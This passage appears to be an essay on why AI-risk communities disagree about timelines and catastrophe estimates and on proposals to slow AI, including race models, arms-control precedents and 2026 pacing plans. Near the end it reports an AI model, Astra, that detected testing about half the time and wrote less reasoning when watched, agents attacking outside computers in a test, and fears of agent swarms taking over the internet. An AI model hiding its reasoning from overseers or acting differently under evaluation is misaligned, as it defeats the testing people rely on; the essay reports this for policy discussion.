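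Rob Bensinger accused a group around Anthropic's leadership and Open Philanthropy of using modesty selectively, to dismiss views they found unwelcome. Shlegeris replied that this badly misdescribed Karnofsky, Cotra, Carlsmith and their former colleagues, who had spent years thinking through misalignment in detail. Habryka thought Bensinger had instead been describing the people who now hold authority in effective altruism. Bensinger apologised for treating the two groups as one.

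### Prestige, incentives and group identity

Wei Dai suggested that because professional philosophers and people from hedge funds founded effective altruism, it may have attracted people who cared about conventional prestige. Rationalists, he thought, might be drawn more to big ideas and to being contrarian, with a small inner circle who hoped to win by unconventional means. This explanation would fit the small grant to MIRI. It would also cast doubt on both groups' estimates, since contrarians have a reason to prefer shocking numbers and people who want to be respectable have a reason to avoid them.

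An Effective Altruism Forum commenter made a harsher version of the second point. The commenter argued that rationalists are a small group with a strong sense of being different from outsiders, that belief in high AI risk is central to their identity, and that such groups are not known for weighing evidence about their central beliefs dispassionately. The commenter acknowledged that rationalists might be an exception because they prize changing one's mind, and that they know more about the subject than other people of similar intelligence.

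Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked on AI safety, blames incentives. He writes in *Richard Ngo's Shortform* that rationalists and effective altruists think clearly about many things but avoid thinking about how incentives and power distort their judgement. He includes himself, because he accepted a job offer without considering this carefully enough. Another commenter thought selection was enough to explain the funders' views, arguing that institutions choose grantmakers for being competent generalists who are comfortable with economic arguments, and that such people tend to give detailed technical forecasts too little weight even without pressure.

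These accounts make different predictions about people's private estimates. If incentives or worries about reputation were the main cause, those estimates should have been more alarming than the published ones. If forecasting style was the cause, the two should match, because a person who trusts base rates trusts them in private too. There is some sign of a gap on timelines, both in the confidential talk of 2018 and in MacAskill's recollection that people around Open Philanthropy expected AI earlier than Cotra did. The evidence of a gap is thinner for the chance of catastrophe. Shlegeris recalls that grantmakers privately put the risk above Carlsmith's figure, but Karnofsky's private and public views seem to have been the same.

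### A rationalist who leaves room for the outside view

In *My AI Opinions* (2026), Scott Alexander, one of the best-known rationalist writers, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs. He gives it a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. His main argument is that METR's measurements and similar evidence suggest the length of task AI can manage is growing exponentially and will reach human level towards the early end of that range.

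He puts the remaining quarter of his probability on dates after 2045. He explains this partly by the chance that he is wrong about everything, but also by a "naive overapplication" of the rule that nothing ever happens and a wish to leave room for the outside view, since some intelligent people expect AI to develop like a normal technology. Outside-view reasons influence his earlier dates as well. He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, but prefers Eli Lifland's later estimates to Kokotajlo's because he tends to agree with Lifland in conversation, can't fully follow one of Kokotajlo's arguments about computing power, and has what he calls "cowardly Outside View reasons".

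The probability he gives to dates after 2045 delays his median by roughly three or four years. If he dropped those dates and scaled up the rest, his new median would fall where his present curve reaches 37.5 per cent. That is halfway between his figures for 2027 and 2034, or about 2030 or 2031. The outside view accounts for only part of the delay.

Alexander's median estimate is that, ten years after AGI, humans would lose any plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. Adding this to his AGI median suggests a date in the mid-2040s, though medians don't add exactly. That is slightly closer to the 2056 that the LessWrong commenter attributed to Cotra than to Yudkowsky's 2028 to 2030. Since Alexander mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, its subsequent move to 2027 gives him a reason to move his dates earlier. His p(doom), which Adelstein reported as about a third,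 is several times MacAskill's, even though MacAskill had given up the outside view by then and Alexander still gives it some weight.

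## Whether the world can coordinate to slow AI

A person's p(doom) does not determine whether they want to slow AI down. MacAskill, whose p(doom) is 1 to 10 per cent, favours slowing the jump from human-level AI to superintelligence. In a mid-2022 survey of researchers who had recently published at two leading machine-learning conferences, 48 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI would turn out extremely badly, for example by causing human extinction, and they were still working on AI. Separating the estimates that a policy depends on helps show whether forecasting style explains disagreements about policy.

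### The estimates behind a policy

A person's view on slowing AI depends on their estimates of the risk if nobody acts, the chance that governments or companies agree on a slowdown and keep to it, the share of the risk that the extra time would remove, and the downsides of slowing. The expected reduction in risk is the product of the first three.

| Risk without action | Chance that a treaty succeeds | Share of the risk it removes | Expected reduction |
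|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | all | 1.5 points |
| 50% | 1% | all | 0.5 points |
| 50% | 3% | all | 1.5 points |
| 5% | 30% | a quarter | 0.4 points |

Someone who puts the risk from AI at 5 per cent and thinks a treaty has a fair chance therefore expects three times as much risk reduction from it as someone at 50 per cent who thinks it is nearly hopeless. The pessimist may still have more reason to campaign, because raising the chance of a treaty by one percentage point removes half a point of risk by the pessimist's estimate and only a twentieth of a point by the other person's.

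A LessWrong commenter whose view was midway between Wei Dai's and that of most AI governance researchers gave real numbers of this kind. The commenter estimated a 5.4 per cent chance that people would build, within 20 years, general AI that resisted correction and was not competent enough at philosophy, and about a 5 per cent chance of the far-reaching cooperation that Wei Dai wants. Multiplying these gives 0.27 percentage points. The commenter thought cooperation was likelier in the cases where general AI arrives, which would make the figure somewhat higher. The commenter wanted more people to work on such cooperation, but was happy for others to pursue less extreme measures that had better odds and would build credibility.

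The downsides of a slowdown are harder to put in the same units. It would delay whatever good AI would do, and people who are ill now may not live to benefit. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has written that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. The delay would apply to new systems, though, and people could keep using the ones they already have.

### What extra time would buy

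MacAskill and Wei Dai both favour slowing down, but disagree about how long a pause has to be. MacAskill argued in an exchange on the Effective Altruism Forum that the value of extra time grows no faster than its logarithm. If the growth is logarithmic, every doubling is worth the same, so stretching the jump to superintelligence from six months to a year does as much good as stretching it from ten years to twenty, and is much easier. He thought the early gains were probably even larger, because a short pause keeps people from being taken by surprise.

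Wei Dai thought that probably only a very long pause, perhaps several decades, would be enough. He was thinking of problems that remain even if AI never takes over, such as whether AI systems can suffer, how to prevent extreme concentrations of power, and how to protect people from very persuasive AI. If a good future requires solving all of them, solving only one does little good. He illustrated this with the function *f(x)* = 1 − 1/2^(1 + *x*/10) and its fourth power. If *x* is the length of the pause in years, *f* can represent the chance of solving one problem and *f*^4 the chance of solving four independent ones.

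| Length of pause | One problem solved | All four solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 1 year | 53% | 8% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

The second decade adds half as much as the first if there is one problem, but slightly more than the first if there are four, in which case a single year adds less than two points. Wei Dai also expected a long pause to give people time to enhance human intelligence, which would speed up the later work. But even on his curve the gains shrink after about 20 years, and the result depends on how many problems have to be solved and how closely they are linked.

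Wei Dai based his estimate of decades on the slow progress of comparable fields, such as the philosophy of mathematics. He had used the same outside view against MIRI in 2013, and here it supports one of the most drastic policies proposed in these communities.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that a slowdown might make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over later, because computing power would keep accumulating in the meantime. Researchers call this an *overhang*. When development resumed, developers could use the accumulated computing power all at once, and progress would be more abrupt than it would have been without the pause. A slowdown that also limited chip production would reduce the overhang.

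### Precedents for restraint

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt. MIRI researchers have drafted an agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until scientists broadly agree that people can build it safely and the public supports doing so. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on MIRI's research, proposes an international body that would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large training runs and restrict some research. The speaker cites arms control as the precedent and considers penalties for countries that break the rules, ranging from sanctions to the destruction of their infrastructure. He admits that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work.

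Arms control has a mixed record. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the five existing nuclear powers keep theirs, whereas a halt to superintelligence would have to bind the countries in the lead. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a class of weapons for all its members, but it set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme for years after signing.

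The biggest AI training runs should be easier to detect than a secret biology laboratory, because they need enormous data centres. They would become harder to detect as algorithms improved and training needed fewer chips. Epoch AI has measured a threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, and at that rate a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 in five years. A treaty that limited only computing power would therefore have to keep lowering its limit, which is a reason to restrict research as well.

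Katja Grace of AI Impacts drew on a wider range of cases in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). She complained that people around her had spent a decade and a half trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet dismissed persuading others not to build a dangerous one as hopelessly ambitious. She had no firm view on whether anyone should slow AI research, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

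Her main evidence was that people often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early genetic engineers organised a moratorium and then agreed on research rules. Many countries have avoided human cloning without any explicit agreement, and China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. Progress can also be slow when nobody is trying to stop it. Alexander Fleming noticed mould's effect on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

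These cases show that people don't always build profitable technologies as fast as they can. But they don't provide a base rate for success, because Grace collected examples of restraint without counting failed attempts, and few of the technologies promised as much power as superintelligence would. The vaccine ban can also support the other side, since it suggests that caution can last for decades and do terrible harm.

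### Races and self-fulfilling forecasts

Grace also observed that the whole world coordinates on not eating sand, without a treaty, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest. She argued that if building superintelligence would kill everyone, including the builder, spreading good information might be enough to stop most people from trying.

She used a simple game to examine when this holds. Two players, each with ten units of wealth, decide whether to build. Building costs one unit, and a player who builds alone takes everything the other has. In an ordinary arms race, these are the only effects. In what Grace calls a "suicide race", both players lose all their wealth if either builds. She then considered a mixture of the two, with a 50 per cent chance of this loss if either player builds. The table gives one player's expected gain or loss.

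| Game | Only you build | Both build | Only the rival builds | Neither builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race | +9 | −1 | −10 | 0 |
| Suicide race | −11 | −11 | −10 | 0 |
| 50% chance of destruction | −1 | −6 | −10 | 0 |

Building is better in the arms race, and holding back is better in the suicide race, regardless of what the rival does. With a 50 per cent chance of destruction, the best choice is to do the same as the rival.

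With the same payoffs and a chance *p* of destruction, building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, so it is worthwhile only when *p* is below 45 per cent. If a rival builds, joining in is worth −1 − 10*p* and holding back is worth −10, so joining in is better until *p* reaches 90 per cent. Grace invented the numbers, and the loss from extinction would be far more than ten times the loss from building AI. If extinction is a loss of 100 units, building alone stops being worthwhile at a risk of about 8 per cent, while the threshold for joining a rival stays at 90 per cent.

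People's estimates of the risk from AI therefore affect whether they think countries can agree to slow it. Someone who puts the risk at 1 per cent will think each side has good reason to keep racing, and will expect a treaty to collapse. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent will think both sides would be content to stop if each trusted the other.

In that situation, a forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent, the payoffs are Grace's original ones, and a player thinks the rival will hold back with probability *q*. Building is worth −6 + 5*q* and holding back is worth −10 + 10*q*, so holding back is better only if *q* is above 80 per cent. If both sides believe a respected forecaster who gives each a 70 per cent chance of holding back, both will build. If they had believed the chance was 90 per cent, both would have held back and lost nothing.

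Announcing a false 90 per cent would be dangerous, since a player who wrongly trusts the rival loses everything. It would be better to make the figure true, for instance by letting each side inspect the other's data centres. It also helps to keep plans separate from forecasts. In 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo's group, which had earlier published the scenario AI 2027, released *AI 2040: Plan A*, about how the United States and China could agree to slow down. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo presents it as a proposal, not a prediction.

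Grace also tried a more detailed model, in which each player divides its effort between safety and speed. In one example, misaligned AI had only a 7 per cent chance of causing doom and another 7 per cent chance of locking in a mediocre future, and the rival put all its effort into speed. The player's best choice was still to work entirely on safety, because the rival would probably win and half the benefit of the player's safety work would pass to it. This result depends on the rival using the safety research. Grace thought her models were probably not very good, but better than the intuitions behind racing.

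### Lost races and permanent pauses

Scott Alexander had listed several reasons to doubt a slowdown, mostly about how rivals and allies would react, and Grace set out to answer them. One was that pressure from AI safety advocates would mostly affect the United States and its most careful companies, giving the lead to less careful people. Another was that a worldwide agreement seemed very hard to reach. Advocates who campaigned could also lose their friends inside AI companies, who were in a position to improve safety there. Grace reported that Yudkowsky, too, had worried about alienating the leading laboratories by spreading fear.

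She replied that if only fear of China keeps the United States from accepting a slowdown, China could propose one and expect the United States to agree. She also doubted that asking for caution betrays researchers who don't want to destroy the world either. But her answers assume that the other side agrees about the danger. A government that thinks the risk is small has reason to suspect that the offer is a trick.

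In American politics, the fear of losing to China leads to very different policies. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, describes a "tech right" that opposes regulation because China might overtake the United States. Senator Bernie Sanders wants an immediate pause, a permanent ban on superintelligence and a treaty with China. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, wants slower development and a national regulator, but would cut China off from American AI instead of negotiating. The guide also names Yudkowsky as a well-known effective altruist, although he distinguishes himself from the movement.

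Other opponents worry that a pause would never end. One Effective Altruism Forum writer thought that accidentally creating a permanent pause was a worse danger than carrying on. The writer still put the chance of extinction within a century at about 65 per cent if no AI cared about humans at all, and at 25 per cent if a few AIs cared or most cared slightly. A critic who strongly disagreed about pausing gave an estimate slightly below 65 per cent for the first case. They disagreed instead about whether developers would manage to train AI systems to care, since the writer expected people to put far more effort into alignment as AI became more capable.

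Some people who worry about AI distrust mass persuasion. A LessWrong commenter argued that there are many more ways to make the situation worse than better, and that newly alarmed people often choose badly. The commenter's example was OpenAI, whose founders were concerned about AI and at first hoped to make AGI safer by giving it to everyone.

The camps don't use the forecasting methods that Yudkowsky's explanation would suggest. MIRI's researchers reason in detail about how AI works, but appeal to precedent when they argue that a treaty is possible. People who expect a treaty to fail usually rely on a model of the actors' incentives. Grace used both precedent and a model of incentives.

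### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

Rob Bensinger has argued that many machine-learning researchers confuse conservative predictions with conservative decisions. In an example he borrows from Yudkowsky in 2001, the planners of a toll bridge should assume that half as many people will cross as expected when they estimate revenue, but that ten times as many will cross, most of them driving fifteen-ton trucks, when they engineer the bridge. Similarly, predicting that AI will have modest effects may sound conservative, but staking the future on that prediction is not a conservative decision.

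Bensinger thinks disaster is very likely, but his argument is meant for people who give it a medium-sized probability. He says that he would not make AI risk a top priority if disaster were very improbable. Someone who puts the chance at 10 per cent can accurately forecast that "it will probably be fine", but that is a poor reason to do nothing.

A commenter replied that most machine-learning researchers don't really hold such probabilities. In the commenter's view, they distrust long abstract arguments, so they will write a number on a survey form without treating extinction as a real possibility when they make decisions. The commenter added that only about 17 per cent of the people contacted had answered the survey, and suggested that experimental evidence would persuade such researchers better. If this is right, their way of forecasting affects their decisions by leading them to disregard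 extinction altogether, rather than to treat it as unlikely.

Under Bensinger's distinction, someone can keep a cautious forecast based on past cases and still support strong precautions, but the distinction doesn't determine which precautions to take. An engineer can strengthen a bridge against heavy traffic without creating some other disaster, but a government that plans for the worst from AI also has to consider the worst that could come of a permanent ban or of losing the lead to a dictatorship. To choose between those dangers, it still has to estimate how likely each one is.

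He also described how silence can prevent action. People wait for a clear sign of danger, but the signs are always open to dispute. Nobody wants to look panicky, so everyone appears calm, and each person is reassured by the others' calm. One person speaking openly may have a large effect, because it reveals how many others were already worried.

### The calls to slow down in 2026

Several people who run AI companies or their research said in September 2026 that progress should slow. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, who believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until shared safety standards were in place for companies, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

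The most detailed proposal came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His essay links to an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and uses the same phrase for his plan. He does not want to stop training or technical progress. He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have. The plan has three steps:

- Each leading company gives independent evaluators lasting access like that of an employee. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
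- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, because of legal obstacles to such agreements.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that everyone is complying.

Anthropic committed itself to the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. The other two steps depend on people it doesn't control.

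Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so he thought studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 they could do both, and he believed that even one or two more years could greatly reduce the risk. But his criticism of a 2023 pause covers only alignment experiments. Inspection systems and treaties also take years to set up, and people could have started on them while models were weak.

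He argued for acting now because AI was helping to build its successors and progress had become much faster since about that summer. He also cited the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked other organisations' computers during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of slightly more capable agents might be able to take over the whole internet.

Rodriguez (2026) recounts in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Safety testers then found that about half the time, Astra could tell it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. OpenAI released the model even though the testers said they could not determine whether it was safe.

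Rodriguez attributes this to incentives. A company that waits gives its rivals time to win customers, investors and researchers, so none wants to slow down first even if all would prefer a slower pace. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety framework has allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections. The pause shows that a company will accept some delay even when it puts the company at a disadvantage. But the pause lasted only a few weeks, far less than the year or two Amodei hopes for, and people who doubt voluntary restraint would have predicted the release that followed.

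Christiano's proposal in November was more specific about what to stop. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises it as a pause in improving algorithms until companies can protect their research secrets and their models' weights, the numerical settings needed to copy a model. If a company with poor security reached a dangerous stage and then stopped, China could steal the model and carry on, and the company would no longer be free to wait. Christiano therefore wants to slow down now, partly to keep the option of slowing down later. In the published lectures, Christiano and Wiblin also describe current fixes for AI misbehaviour as promising but partial.

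This reverses the usual argument about China, because poor security makes racing less useful to the country in the lead. Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agrees that theft could be a serious problem, but thinks people worry far too much about rivals catching up on their own, even if the top American companies paused for a substantial period. If he is right, American companies could slow down for a while without waiting for a treaty.

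Many advocates of slowing AI expect international agreement to be the hardest part. The 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* argues that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably restrain AI a good deal, even if that delayed its benefits. It is fairly pessimistic about both domestic regulation and international restraint, but less so about domestic regulation. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving is somewhat more optimistic, because he thinks a slowdown might require agreement among fewer than ten company heads and political leaders. He recommends starting with defences that a country can build alone, then short pauses around especially dangerous training runs, then longer international pauses.

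Others prefer measures that can pass now. Wiblin wrote *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* after the Democrats had won large majorities in the November elections. He thought an AI bill could probably get the 60 votes needed to advance in the Senate, but President Trump opposed binding rules, and overriding his veto would take 67 votes there and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin therefore suggested starting with proposals that both parties might support, such as protecting model weights from theft, tightening controls on chip exports to China, and making companies report serious incidents to Congress. Although MIRI argues from treaties rather than vote counts, the two plans are compatible, because secure weights and control over chips would make a later agreement easier to enforce. Wiblin also thought the export controls would strengthen the American position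 if the government ever wanted a treaty with China.

Public opinion had become more favourable to slowing AI than many people once expected. Wiblin reports that 67 per cent of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly and 2 per cent think it is advancing too slowly. Four in five, including almost 80 per cent of Republicans, want the government to keep safety rules even if they slow development. These polls support Grace's 2022 argument that convincing people would not be very hard, which she based partly on conversations with taxi drivers and strangers. Her critics' doubts about what worried people would do are harder to dismiss. Wiblin estimated that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue in the election, and he did not think public concern was yet high enough to overcome a veto.
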